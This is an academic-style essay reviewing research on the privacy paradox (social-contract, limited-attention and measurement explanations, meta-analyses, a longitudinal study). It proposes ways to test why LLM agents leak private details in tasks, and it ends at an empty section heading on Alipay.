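Present bias has no obvious counterpart in a language model, because an agent has no gains or harms of its own to discount. The idea of limited attention is easier to apply to models. Like the survey respondents who forgot about the card company, a model might answer correctly when asked about sharing medical details, yet fail to use that answer when rescheduling a meeting.

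If limited foresight and attention explain the gap, leakage should increase with task load. A researcher could test this by adding calendar entries, longer email threads and more steps before the final message, while keeping the private fact, the recipients and the norm the same. A reminder about privacy just before the agent acts should then reduce leakage. The view that stated values have little influence on behaviour gives no reason to expect either change.

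The reminder should prompt the agent to consider privacy without telling it what to do. An agent might follow a rule such as "Do not mention anyone's health" even if it had no relevant value before. A question such as "Does this message raise any privacy issues?" is a better test, because it leaves the judgement to the model. The researcher also has to check that the agent still passes on what the recipients need.

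Judgement questions direct the model to privacy, so a high score shows that it judges well when prompted to consider privacy. If limited attention explains the gap, that score should predict disclosure well in short tasks and in tasks with a privacy reminder, but less well as tasks get longer.

Only a model's conduct in real tasks can show whether its foresight and attention are limited as people's are, because a model can evidently act out human limits on request. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models act as human participants in several experiments, including the gift-card and control experiments. The models averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the human results. They did better when the prompt told them to reason with limited attention and to weigh the loss of privacy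 against the benefits.

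## The view that disclosure follows a social contract about how information is used

Someone who describes a symptom to a doctor expects the doctor to use it for a diagnosis, and perhaps for medical research, but not to sell it to a drug company's marketers. *Understanding Privacy Online* (Martin, 2015) argues that most disclosure is like this. People share information on the understanding that the recipient will follow certain rules, so they haven't given up the privacy they expected, and sharing doesn't contradict their concern for it.

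Martin's view differs from the privacy calculus, in which people give up some privacy in return for a benefit. Martin holds that people negotiate the rules for using their information and still fully expect the recipient to follow them.

### The terms of the contract

Martin adapts a theory from business ethics, by Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, that has two levels of agreement. A general contract lets each community make its own rules, provided that its members consent, can object and can leave. Within those limits, each community develops a local contract. A community can be a marriage, a team at work, or a website and its users.

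To explain why such rules would arise, Martin imagines people living as "a scattering of recluses" who know nothing about each other. Their privacy is complete, but they can't trade or make friends. Few people would want this, and prisons use something close to it as a punishment. So people share selectively, and their rules cover what information they share, who may have it and how the recipient may use it. A recipient who changes any of these terms breaks the contract. For example, when Facebook bought the fitness app Moves, the app's users found that a company they hadn't dealt with could now see their data.

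People rarely state these rules, so their consent is often hypothetical. Martin suggests asking what reasonable people would agree to if they could consent, object and leave. A practice can fail this test even if users clicked "I agree". For example, Verizon, an American phone company, offered to map its customers' movements and browsing for other businesses. The written privacy notice arguably allowed this, but that doesn't show that customers would have accepted it as a condition of having a phone.

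The firm's duties therefore continue after a user discloses information. If a firm only has to give notice, it has an incentive to write a vague notice that nobody reads. As a party to the social contract, the firm has to find out what its users expect and respect those expectations, whatever the notice says.

The hypothetical part of the theory is also the most open to dispute. Martin proposes using surveys as evidence of what people would agree to, and cites one in which 80% of respondents worried about third parties getting data they had shared. That finding shows what users want but not what users and a firm would both accept, especially if the service would cost more without the extra income from sharing data.

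### Martin's experiments

*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the claim that people who disclose information don't care about privacy. The strong version is that they have no remaining expectations about the information. The weak version is that they have expectations but readily trade them for benefits.

To test both, Martin ran four surveys with 1,573 Americans in total. Each participant read forty short descriptions of imaginary websites and rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this website". The descriptions randomly varied the type of site, the information it collected, how long it kept the information and what benefit it provided in return. Some surveys added a further use of the data or a security breach. The table shows how each addition affected the trust rating, compared with descriptions that lacked it.

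| Added to the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The site sells the data to a tracking company | −48.8 |
| The site sends advertising to the user's friends and contacts | −46.8 |
| The site may run research experiments on its users | −18.6 |
| The site removes names and uses the data to improve its service | +9.2 |
| An outsider exploits a flaw and downloads user records | −47.9 |

The last row comes from a separate survey, but it suggests people distrust a site that sells their data about as much as one that lets a hacker steal it. When Martin put sales and hacks in the same survey, the hack reduced trust somewhat more (−36.8 against −30.9). Benefits had a much smaller effect. In the survey that included sales, offering discounts, tailored services or a faster site raised trust by only six to eight points compared with using the data for targeted advertising.

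These results are good evidence against the strong claim, because participants cared a lot about what happened to information that a site already had. However, every description began by stating that the site "silently collects" the data. That wording may have lowered trust overall, and it doesn't describe a person sharing information with an understanding of how it will be used. But it can't explain the differences between uses, since it appeared in all the descriptions.

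The surveys count less against the weak claim. People can distrust a website and still use it because it is useful, which is roughly what believers in the privacy paradox think people do. The participants also didn't have to give anything up to rate a site as untrustworthy.

Martin therefore added a game with real money. Each player started a round with 30 cents and could keep it or pass it to a partner. The partner was described as a website with responses programmed by its designer. Passing tripled the money to 90 cents, which the website could split equally or keep. The 656 players learned that the designer's site avoided tracking its users, that it sold their data through an advertising network, or that hackers had recently attacked it.

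In the first round, 73% of players passed the money to the site that avoided tracking, compared with 64% for each of the other two. In a separate run that gave no information about privacy, 72% passed the money, so the difference looks more like a penalty for selling data than a reward for protecting it. But the effect was small and barely distinguishable from chance. By the fourth round, the gap between the site that avoided tracking and the one that sold data had shrunk from nine percentage points to three.

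The game shows at most that people are warier of a partner that sells data. The players may have reasoned that a site willing to sell its users' data would also keep their 45 cents. None of the players disclosed anything, and nearly two-thirds dealt with the data seller anyway.

Martin also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Many people disapprove of discrimination but work for firms that discriminate. Nobody calls this a "discrimination paradox" or concludes that the workers don't mind. Instead, we ask why the firms behave badly. The comparison works well for services that people can hardly avoid, such as a phone, but less well for a loyalty card, which a shopper can turn down while losing only a few small discounts.

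### General attitudes and particular cases

If the social-contract account is right, who receives information and why should predict a person's reaction to a disclosure better than their general level of concern about privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, tested this with 569 people. They first replicated parts of two well-known kinds of survey. One asks how sensitive various types of information are. The other, devised by the legal scholar Alan Westin, uses general questions to classify people as privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" or "unconcerned". Participants then rated how well a series of situations met their privacy expectations. The situations varied systematically in who received the information and how it was used.

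Participants' reactions to sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and how it was used, and relatively little on their Westin category. Even the "unconcerned" participants judged that the situations, on average, did not meet their expectations, and people in all three categories largely agreed about what counted as a violation. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that survey questions that leave out the context are too ambiguous to compare with behaviour. A person asked whether health information is sensitive may be thinking of a doctor seeing it or of an employer seeing it.

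Daniel Solove makes the point on logical grounds in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He distinguishes attitudes to privacy, which concern a general value, from behaviour in an experiment, which is a decision about one risk in one setting. Cofone summarises Solove as regarding the paradox as an illusion that comes from confusing the two. A student who reveals their income to a DVD shop has judged that this shop is unlikely to do much harm with it. That judgement doesn't show how much the student values privacy, just as crossing a quiet road against the lights doesn't show that someone is indifferent to being run over.

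Under Solove's distinction, a single disclosure doesn't show that a person places a low value on privacy. But general attitudes can still affect behaviour, and we would hardly call something an attitude if it never affected any particular decision. In the Berlin shopping experiment, general concern about privacy predicted who withheld their home address. The distinction also doesn't apply to people who broke specific plans, as participants did in the study by Norberg, Horne and Horne.

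Some evidence suggests that the recipient affects people's behaviour as well as their judgements. In *The Privacy Paradox II*, Wittes and Kohse surveyed people about their reading and shopping. Readers of the erotic novel *Fifty Shades of Grey* were more likely to have used an e-reader than readers of *The Hunger Games*. Respondents were also almost twice as likely to prefer buying online when the product was sensitive and personal as when it was a general household item. An e-reader gives the retailer a record of the book but hides the cover from people nearby. People who choose one may care a good deal about privacy, but mainly from those around them. These are self-reports, and the two novels' readers may differ in other ways.

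### Unknowable uses and resignation

The social contract account assumes that people have some idea of what a recipient will do with their information. Cofone argues that they often can't know this. They face "structural uncertainty", meaning they lack the information about future harm they need to choose well. This goes further than the claim that people are too busy or biased to use the facts. The risk to a person changes each time a company sells or loses their record, and nobody could have told them the odds when they disclosed it.

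In Cofone's experiment on temptation and uncertainty, 357 people chose between a $5 coffee voucher and a $7 one that required publishing their name and favourite drink on a promotional website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. The voucher would arrive on the same date either way.

| Condition | Private voucher now | Publication voucher now | Decide later |
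|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for either | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing now costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone interprets the jump to 61% as a sign that people want to keep their options open until they know more. But people who waited in that condition also got an extra dollar, and may have waited only for the money. A fairer comparison is between the 17 people who gave up a dollar to wait and the 12 who gave up a dollar to secure the private voucher at once, but these numbers are too small to distinguish between the explanations. Another 35 people gave up a dollar to choose publication immediately. They probably wanted to avoid another email, since they were neither waiting for information nor protecting themselves from temptation.

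The argument for structural uncertainty is stronger than this experiment, and it also counts against the social contract view, because people can't have agreed to uses that nobody could foresee. A defender could reply that people agreed to broad limits, such as "only for running this service", which cover unforeseen uses. Otherwise the contract must be hypothetical, and then it may set a standard for how firms should behave but can't explain why people disclosed.

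A second difficulty is that many people seem to expect recipients to break the rules. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper argued in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) that more than half of Americans were resigned, meaning that they wanted control over their information but believed they had already lost it. Martin criticises privacy notices by citing a survey in which 91% of respondents felt they had lost control of their data. But that finding also counts against the idea that people disclose because they trust the recipient.

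ChatGPT users show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. They still valued some privacy, since on average they said they would refuse to give the chatbot access to their email or search history, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month.

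Resigned people don't contradict themselves when they disclose, because they think holding back is pointless. But from the outside their behaviour looks the same as consent. Rader (2023), in *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance*, found in an experiment with 746 people that beliefs about what others do and approve of influence whether people use devices in ways that expose their data. A community could therefore appear to have a norm of free sharing that most of its members privately dislike. Martin's hypothetical test is useful here because it is based on what people would agree to if leaving were a real option.

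### Can the view be refuted?

Someone can defend any disclosure as reasonable by describing a norm that would have permitted it. Martin acknowledges that locally defined norms make theories of this kind difficult to test. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing the norms first. They can ask one group of people which uses are acceptable, then test whether another group discloses less when a recipient announces an unacceptable use.

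The Berlin shop study came close to such a test, and its result counted against the social contract account. The harsher privacy statement had no detectable effect on what shoppers disclosed. Perhaps they ignored the statement and assumed that the shop would behave as shops usually do, but that defence works only if people's assumptions can be measured separately from their behaviour. Brandimarte and colleagues' study gave the account more support, since students were more guarded when faculty could see their profiles.

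Judgements don't always follow the predicted pattern either. Tran and colleagues showed each ChatGPT user thirty situations in which someone shared their conversations, varying seven features of the situations. The recipient could be a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology firm, and the purpose could be medical, commercial or scientific. Neither recipient nor purpose had a detectable effect on how appropriate people found the sharing. Their judgements depended on whether the user had consented, and whether someone had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details.

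This result contradicts the simple version of the view, in which recipient and purpose matter most. Contextual integrity can accommodate it, because consent is one of the conditions under which information moves. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. A theory that can accommodate both this result and Martin and Nissenbaum's needs to specify in advance which features will matter in which setting.

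Regret is another test of the social contract account. The account easily explains how people react when a recipient breaks the rules, because they have good reason to resent the recipient and no reason to blame themselves. Cofone offers the casual observation that people who complain about data misuse usually express surprise rather than remorse, and that social network users, unlike dieters, don't typically vow to stop sharing and then fail.

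But people also regret disclosures that reached only the people they intended. Someone who tells close friends an embarrassing story may regret it the next morning, even if the friends keep it to themselves and so break no contract. Present bias explains this case better, since the pleasure of telling the story came first and the embarrassment later. The social-contract view can offer at most a right to leave the contract. Martin mentions the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have old information removed, as a way to provide this.

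### Recipient and purpose in an agent's disclosures

The agent that read the note about Maria's chemotherapy is more like the websites that Martin's consumers use than like the consumers themselves, because it already holds information that someone entrusted to it. The manager may have given it access to the calendar out of resignation or misplaced trust, but neither can excuse the agent's disclosures.

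The view predicts that a model's disclosures will depend on the recipient and the purpose. An agent should send Maria's treatment dates to the personnel officer arranging the sick leave she has requested, but leave them out of an email to the team about a meeting. A researcher could test this by changing only who receives the message and why, while keeping the private fact and the length of the task the same. The model's score on a general privacy questionnaire should then add little to the prediction, and much less than its answer to a judgement question that names the recipient and the purpose.

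Two results would count against the view. An agent might disclose the fact as often to the team as to the personnel officer, for instance by including it whenever it seemed relevant to the message. Or models with higher general privacy scores might disclose less to everyone, including people who need the information, which would suggest general caution rather than attention to norms. Tran and colleagues' findings are a reason to vary consent as well as the recipient. An agent that responds to Maria's permission but not to who receives the information would be following part of the contract, and a test that varied only the recipient would not detect this.

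## The view that the gap comes from how concern and behaviour are measured

Psychologists debated a similar mismatch between attitudes and behaviour long before online shopping existed. For a study published in 1934, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and virtually every hotel and restaurant served them. When he later wrote to ask whether these businesses would accept Chinese guests, almost all that replied said no. Many later studies also found that attitudes failed to predict behaviour. In a 1969 review, Wicker found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, and he essentially called for psychologists to abandon the idea of attitudes.

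*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of these failures to measurement. The measurement account explains the privacy paradox in the same way, by questions that are too general and measures that are too noisy.

### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe a behaviour by its action, target, setting and time. For example, someone might post (action) a phone number (target) on Facebook (setting) this week (time). An attitude has the same four elements, though a survey question may leave some unspecified. Under the compatibility principle, an attitude predicts a behaviour well only if researchers measure both for the same elements. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes and behaviour were strongly related only when at least the action and target matched.

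A question about someone's concern for online privacy specifies no action or time, and its target could be anything from a credit-card number to a holiday photo. The principle therefore gives little reason to expect the answer to predict whether that person posts a phone number.

The best evidence for the principle comes from eight studies that varied only how well the measures of attitude and behaviour matched. Ajzen and colleagues report that attitudes to the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, explaining 29% of the variation in behaviour, while general attitudes correlated at 0.13, explaining 2%.

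General attitudes predict behaviour better when it is measured across many acts. In a 1974 study, attitudes to religion predicted single religious acts poorly but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 acts. Believers may act on their faith in different ways, such as giving money or time, so a single act doesn't capture all of them. Privacy may work in the same way, since one worried person might use a false name and another might hide their profile. This could explain why, in Acquisti and Gross's Facebook survey, worry had little relation to posting any one fact but a clearer relation to posting several together.

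### Dienlin and Trepte's test

Ajzen later developed the theory of planned behaviour, in which intention depends on other people's expectations and a sense of control as well as attitude. Behaviour can therefore depart from attitude for ordinary reasons. Someone may think using a nickname on Facebook is a good idea but use their real name because all their friends do. Someone else may want to hide their posts from colleagues but be unable to work out the settings.

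Dienlin and Trepte (2015), in *Is the privacy paradox a relic of the past?*, applied the theory to 595 people who answered a German online survey about Facebook. They first repeated the usual test and found that general privacy concern had no significant relation to how often people posted, or to whether they used their real first name or surname, gave a phone number, or posted political or religious views. The one exception was that more concerned people were slightly less likely to give their home address (a correlation of −0.13).

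Dienlin and Trepte then changed the measures. They separated concern, which is always negative, from attitude, which can also be favourable. To measure attitudes, they asked whether specific behaviours, such as posting identifying information on Facebook, were useful, dangerous, good or bad. They also split privacy into three kinds and measured behaviour for each with three graded questions instead of mostly yes-or-no ones.

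| Kind of privacy | Behaviour measured | Effect of matching attitude | Effect of general concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | How little identifying information the profile held | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Social | How tightly the user restricted access to the profile | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Psychological | How impersonal the profile was | 0.55 | 0.14 |

These figures are standardised coefficients, which Dienlin and Trepte interpret on the same scale as correlations. General concern affected behaviour indirectly, through attitudes, and had no direct effect. More concerned people viewed posting personal information more negatively, and people who viewed it more negatively posted less. Dienlin and Trepte conclude that the paradox disappears under these conditions.

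That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. People reported their attitudes, intentions and behaviour in one sitting, so those who had already posted a lot may have described posting as harmless to seem consistent. The questions about intention and behaviour were also nearly identical. One asked how much identifying information people currently wanted to provide on Facebook, and another asked how much they had posted so far. Because Dienlin and Trepte changed several things at once, their study can't show how much of the improvement came from matching.

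### How noise weakens a correlation

Even well-matched measures can be noisy. Gross (2023), in *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales*, distinguishes validity, which is whether a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to measure, from reliability, which is whether it does so consistently. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than error. Low reliability makes a correlation look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation:

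r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of concern × reliability of behaviour)

If the true correlation between concern and disclosure is −0.40, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a study would find a correlation of about −0.24. This is because measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is about 0.59 here. A study needs about 47 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.40 at the usual significance level, but nearly three times as many to detect one of −0.24.

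Attenuation can't explain every null result, however. The concern scale in Dienlin and Trepte's survey had a reliability of 0.84, and its correlation with using a real first name was −0.03. Even if people's answers about their names had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for noise would only change the estimate to −0.05. Noise can't explain the level gap either, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. The correction also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same people exaggerate both their concern and their caution, the correlation may look stronger than it is.

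A reliable questionnaire can also fail to predict behaviour. In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating, then gave them chances to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. Armitage and Christian point out that Corey's attitude scale was established and reliable, yet it correlated with behaviour at only 0.02.

### Faults in the standard questionnaire

Many privacy studies measure concern with a ten-item questionnaire from 2004 called Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC-10). Researchers have also given it to language models. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Its three sub-scales cover having control over personal information, being aware of how companies use it, and being bothered by its collection.

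*Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (Groß, 2020) tested the questionnaire on three samples totalling about 1,000 people. Groß also wrote the later 2023 chapter. The 2020 paper mainly used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers group together as the questionnaire's design implies. The three sub-scales emerged as separate dimensions, but Control and Awareness each failed tests of whether they measured a single thing, and their reliability was below the usual minimum of 0.70. The table shows the results for the main sample.

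| Sub-scale | Average score in IUIPC-10 | Reliability in IUIPC-10 | Reliability in IUIPC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.93 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Awareness | 6.51 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Collection | 5.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Much of the problem came from two statements, one in Control and one in Awareness, that each combine two ideas. For example, one is about the importance of being both aware and knowledgeable, but someone might care about only one of these. Groß removed both statements to make IUIPC-8, which fitted the data well in a separate validation sample.

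Groß warns that low reliability makes it harder to show that concern affects behaviour, even when the true relation is substantial. This is correct, but removing the two statements helps only a little. With a perfect measure of behaviour, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as −0.32 using the old Awareness sub-scale and −0.35 using the new one. The two statements are therefore unlikely to explain why a study finds almost no relation between concern and behaviour.

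The wording of the other statements may matter more. The questionnaire uses the word "privacy" four times, and agreement always indicates more concern. Few people would disagree that companies should disclose how they use data. Groß therefore argues that an average above the midpoint of 4 doesn't show that a group is especially sensitive about privacy. This weakens the evidence for a level gap, since the high average concern may come partly from how the questions are worded.

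Different questionnaires may not measure the same thing. Groß reports a correlation of only about 0.25 between the total IUIPC score and the concern scale that Dienlin and Trepte drew on. Two good measures of the same kind of concern should correlate much more strongly.

### Bunched scores and approved answers

High average scores also leave little room for variation. On the Awareness sub-scale, the standard deviation in Groß's main sample was only about half a point. Behaviour can also vary little. In Dienlin and Trepte's survey, 85% of people used their real first name on Facebook and only 3% gave a phone number. This restricted range weakens correlations even when the measures are perfect. If concern varies half as much in a sample as in the whole population, a correlation of −0.40 shrinks to about −0.21 under standard assumptions.

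People may also overstate their concern because they think others will approve. This weakens the correlation between concern and disclosure only if some people exaggerate more than others. If everyone added one point, the average would rise but the correlation would stay the same. Psychologists long suspected that this bias hid the link between attitudes and behaviour, so they tried asking disguised questions and measuring physical signs such as sweating. But Ajzen and colleagues report that in the few studies that tested this, direct questions predicted behaviour better.

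Asking people to report their own behaviour can distort the measured correlation between privacy concern and behaviour. Poor memory can weaken it and a wish to seem consistent can strengthen it, so recorded behaviour is better evidence.

Another explanation, suggested by Donald Campbell in 1963, is that saying something is often easier than doing it. Rejecting Chinese guests by letter took only moderate prejudice, but turning away a couple at the door took more. In the same way, agreeing with a statement about privacy may take only mild concern, while refusing a discount takes strong concern. Average concern and disclosure could then both be high even if the most concerned people were always the ones who refused.

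The evidence for Campbell's idea is mixed. In one experiment, some people agreed to donate to a scholarship fund when the question was hypothetical but refused when the payment was real. If Campbell were right, these people would have had only lukewarm attitudes to donating, but their attitudes were as favourable as those of people who agreed both times.

### People who sound indifferent but protect themselves

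If the questions are crude, some people should appear to care less than their behaviour suggests. Colnago and colleagues looked for this reverse paradox. They asked 60 Americans how they protected their privacy and compiled a list of 77 behaviours, such as blocking people on social media or lowering their voice during a sensitive conversation. Another 255 people then reported how often they did ten behaviours drawn at random from the list. On average, they had done 7.7 of the ten at least once.

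Three days later, 73 of these people rated general statements about privacy, such as "My life is an open book", and statements about the specific behaviours. Of the 73, 71% had at least one mismatch, a loose standard that required only one dismissive answer and one protective behaviour. The figure fell to 23% when Colnago and colleagues counted only behaviours done mainly for privacy and only people who agreed that they were perhaps not particularly concerned about it.

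A follow-up asked 49 people for explanations. The most common, given for 43% of the general mismatches, was that the protective behaviour had reduced their concern. One person was unworried "because [of] all the settings I have in place". This is a problem for any study that correlates concern with behaviour at a single moment. Concern may lead people to protect themselves, and protection may then make them less concerned. The two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even though concern influenced what people did.

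Some people also wanted privacy without worrying about it, which a questionnaire about worry would miss. In about two-thirds of the mismatches involving a specific concern, the person rejected the statement of concern but agreed with a matching statement of preference. One participant explained that avoiding government surveillance was "a stand based on my values, not my concerns".

The study is small and relies on self-reports, and most of the original participants didn't return for the second part. It is still good evidence that a low concern score doesn't mean indifference. It also suggests that matching concern statements more closely to behaviours won't remove every discrepancy. Even with statements written for the specific behaviours, 45% of the participants did something protective while denying the corresponding concern.

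### Gaps that remain after matching

Defenders of the paradox reply that some studies matched their measures of concern and behaviour and still found a gap. Colnago and colleagues cite several; for example, Norberg, Horne and Horne found that people disclosed more than they had specifically said they would. In another, *Putting the privacy paradox to the test* (2019), Barth, de Jong and colleagues tried to rule out a lack of technical knowledge, privacy awareness or money as explanations. According to Colnago and colleagues, even specific attitudes to app privacy did not predict which apps people downloaded in that study.

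Research outside privacy supports this reply. Ajzen and colleagues summarise research in which between 26% and 57% of people who intend to use condoms, have a cancer screening or exercise fail to do so. People who don't intend to do these things rarely do them. The questions in these studies closely match the behaviour, so vague wording can't explain the failures.

Supporters of the measurement account can answer that intentions change before people act on them. In one study, students stated twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over a vacation. Intentions correlated with later reports of studying at 0.58 among students whose intentions had stayed stable, but at only 0.08 among those whose intentions had changed. Norberg, Horne and Horne also left weeks between asking about intentions and requesting the information. But if people's plans changed in those weeks, their answers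 may have been accurate when they gave them. The gap would then be real, and present bias would be one possible cause.

### Matched questions for language models

If poor measurement explains the gap in language models, the gap should shrink as the question matches the act more closely. For the email about Maria's chemotherapy, a general privacy questionnaire should be the worst predictor. A judgement question that specifies the manager, the team, the illness and Maria's request to keep it private should predict better. Showing the model the exact email and asking whether to send it should predict better still. A general questionnaire should be more useful for predicting how much a model leaks in total across many varied tasks than for predicting what it does with one email.

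The researcher should ask these questions in a separate session from the task, because a question asked in the same session could act as a reminder and change what the agent does. Under the measurement account, a matched question predicts disclosure better, while under the limited-attention account, a reminder reduces disclosure. If the questions and the task shared a session, the researcher couldn't tell these two effects apart.

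Noise should be a smaller problem with models than with people, because researchers can repeat a question or task many times. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten runs has a reliability of about 0.91, provided the errors are independent. But repetition doesn't correct loaded wording or create variation when every model scores close to 7. To get variation, researchers need questions on which models disagree, including some about cases where sharing is appropriate.

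GPT-4's results on PrivacyLens count somewhat against this account. It leaked information far more often than it misjudged a case, even though the questions and tasks concerned the same cases. A defender of the account could reply that judging a disclosure and writing an email are different actions, so the match was incomplete. But better measurement won't remove the gap if a model consistently rejects an email when asked about it and consistently sends the same email as an agent with the same information.

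## What meta-analyses, long-term studies and replications found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it is less likely than a single study to miss a real relation between privacy concern and disclosure or to find one by chance. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, but more concerned people were less likely to share information and more likely to protect themselves. These patterns held across gender, culture and national legal systems.

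Privacy concern was weakly related to sharing. The average correlation was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.07), and Dienlin and colleagues report that it came from 37 studies. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more worried of two randomly chosen people would share less about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if concern and sharing were unrelated. Differences in concern account for less than 2% of the variation in sharing.

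Many studies are too small to reliably detect a correlation as weak as −0.13. The median sample in the meta-analysis was 300 people, which gives about a 60% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance requires 762 people. Acquisti and Gross's Facebook survey, with about 200 members, had less than a 50% chance. A small real effect would therefore produce many of the null results that researchers have taken as evidence for the paradox.

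Privacy concern may predict protective behaviour better than it predicts sharing. In *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) surveyed 1,398 American users about their concern that other people, or companies and governments, would see their information. Each concern predicted the matching protective behaviour, such as limiting who sees a post or avoiding topics that might interest the police (standardised coefficients of 0.22 and 0.24). This makes sense if worried people keep posting but restrict their audience. However, the survey relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, all given in one sitting.

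### A dispute over a correlation near zero

Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) also pooled earlier studies in *A meta-analysis to explore privacy cognition and information disclosure of internet users*, but concluded that the paradox exists. They found that privacy concern affected what people intended to disclose but not what they actually disclosed.

Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, found serious errors in this analysis. Yu and colleagues had compared two statistical models, one with a direct link from concern to disclosure and one without. They reported that the model with the link fitted much worse, and took this as evidence that concern had no effect. But a model with that many links must fit the pooled correlations perfectly, whatever they are, and it did when Dienlin and Sun reran it.

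The direct link was also the wrong thing to test, because it leaves out any effect that concern has through intention. If a worried person decides not to post a phone number and then doesn't, concern has changed what they disclosed. But that effect would appear in the indirect path, and the analysis could still show no direct effect.

The simple correlation between concern and disclosure includes both paths. Yu and colleagues reported it as −0.063 (interval −0.120 to −0.005), which is tiny but statistically significant. The perceived risk of sharing was more strongly related to disclosure, at −0.165. Dienlin and Sun couldn't check these figures against the original studies because Yu and colleagues hadn't published the individual results.

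Even if a correlation is estimated correctly, researchers still have to decide how weak it must be to count as a paradox. Dienlin and Sun suggest treating correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The interval from Baruh and colleagues lies entirely outside this range, which counts against the paradox, but the interval from Yu and colleagues overlaps it, so that result is inconclusive. With a range from −0.10 to 0.10, both results would be inconclusive.

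Dienlin and Sun also calculate that Yu and colleagues' data favour a correlation stronger than −0.05 over the alternatives by about 7.5 to one. That ratio looks too high. If the published interval reflects a bell curve centred on −0.063, only about two-thirds of the curve lies beyond −0.05, so the odds are closer to two to one. Dienlin also acknowledges having mostly found evidence against the paradox in earlier work.

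Still, Dienlin and Sun are right that Yu and colleagues didn't show that the relation is zero. In practice, though, a correlation of −0.063 differs little from zero. If you guessed that the more concerned of two random people would disclose less, you'd be right only about 52% of the time. A correlation this weak may show that people's stated concern has some relation to what they disclose, but it is almost useless for predicting what a particular person will disclose.

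Results also varied across the studies behind both averages. Yu and colleagues found that the relation depended on the type of platform. In *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, Luu and Harrison (2026) report a newer set of meta-analyses covering 305 papers, which they ran partly because findings on the effects of concern still conflicted.

### Following the same people for a year

Most of these studies compare worried people with less worried people at one point in time. The two groups may also differ in age, education or how they use the internet, and any of these could affect what they share. Dienlin and colleagues therefore surveyed the same German internet users three times at six-month intervals, beginning in May 2014. The final sample was 1,403 people. In each survey, people reported their privacy concern and how often they gave out ten kinds of information online, such as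 their name, address or financial details.

People who were more concerned about privacy than others across the year shared slightly less, with a correlation of −0.09 and an interval from −0.15 to −0.02. People also shared slightly less when they were more concerned than they usually were, with a correlation of −0.10 in the first survey. Stable differences between people can't explain this second correlation, because each person is compared with their own average. But something else, such as a news story about surveillance, could have changed both concern and sharing at the same time.

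A rise in concern had no detectable effect on sharing six months later (0.01), and a rise in sharing had none on concern six months later (−0.03). Dienlin and colleagues suggest that concern may affect sharing in less than six months, or that long-term effects are too small to detect. The study therefore shows that concern and sharing vary together a little, but not that one causes the other.

Survey respondents also said whether they thought it sensible to give out each of the same ten kinds of information. This attitude predicted sharing far better than general concern did. The last column of the table shows how often each measure would correctly identify which of two randomly chosen people shares more, assuming the data follow bell curves.

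| Measure used to predict sharing | Correlation with sharing | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| General concern, Yu and colleagues | −0.06 | 52% |
| General concern, Dienlin and colleagues | −0.09 | 53% |
| General concern, Baruh and colleagues | −0.13 | 54% |
| Attitude to sharing the same information, Dienlin and colleagues | 0.66 | 73% |

The rise from 53% to 73% within one study strongly supports matching the question to the behaviour, though some of it may come from people trying to sound consistent, as in Dienlin and Trepte's survey. The attitude was much worse at tracking changes within a person. When people thought sharing was more sensible than usual, they also shared more than usual, but the correlation was only 0.15.

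Measurement noise can't explain the weak result for general concern. In the first survey, the concern scale had a reliability of 0.95 and the sharing scale 0.91, so correcting for noise would change the result only from −0.09 to about −0.10. The difference must come mainly from what the questions were about.

The first survey's averages are also relevant to the level gap. Concern averaged 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, and sharing averaged 2.12 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("daily"). These people were fairly worried and reported sharing such details only occasionally, which does not look much like a contradiction.

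### What Alipay's records add

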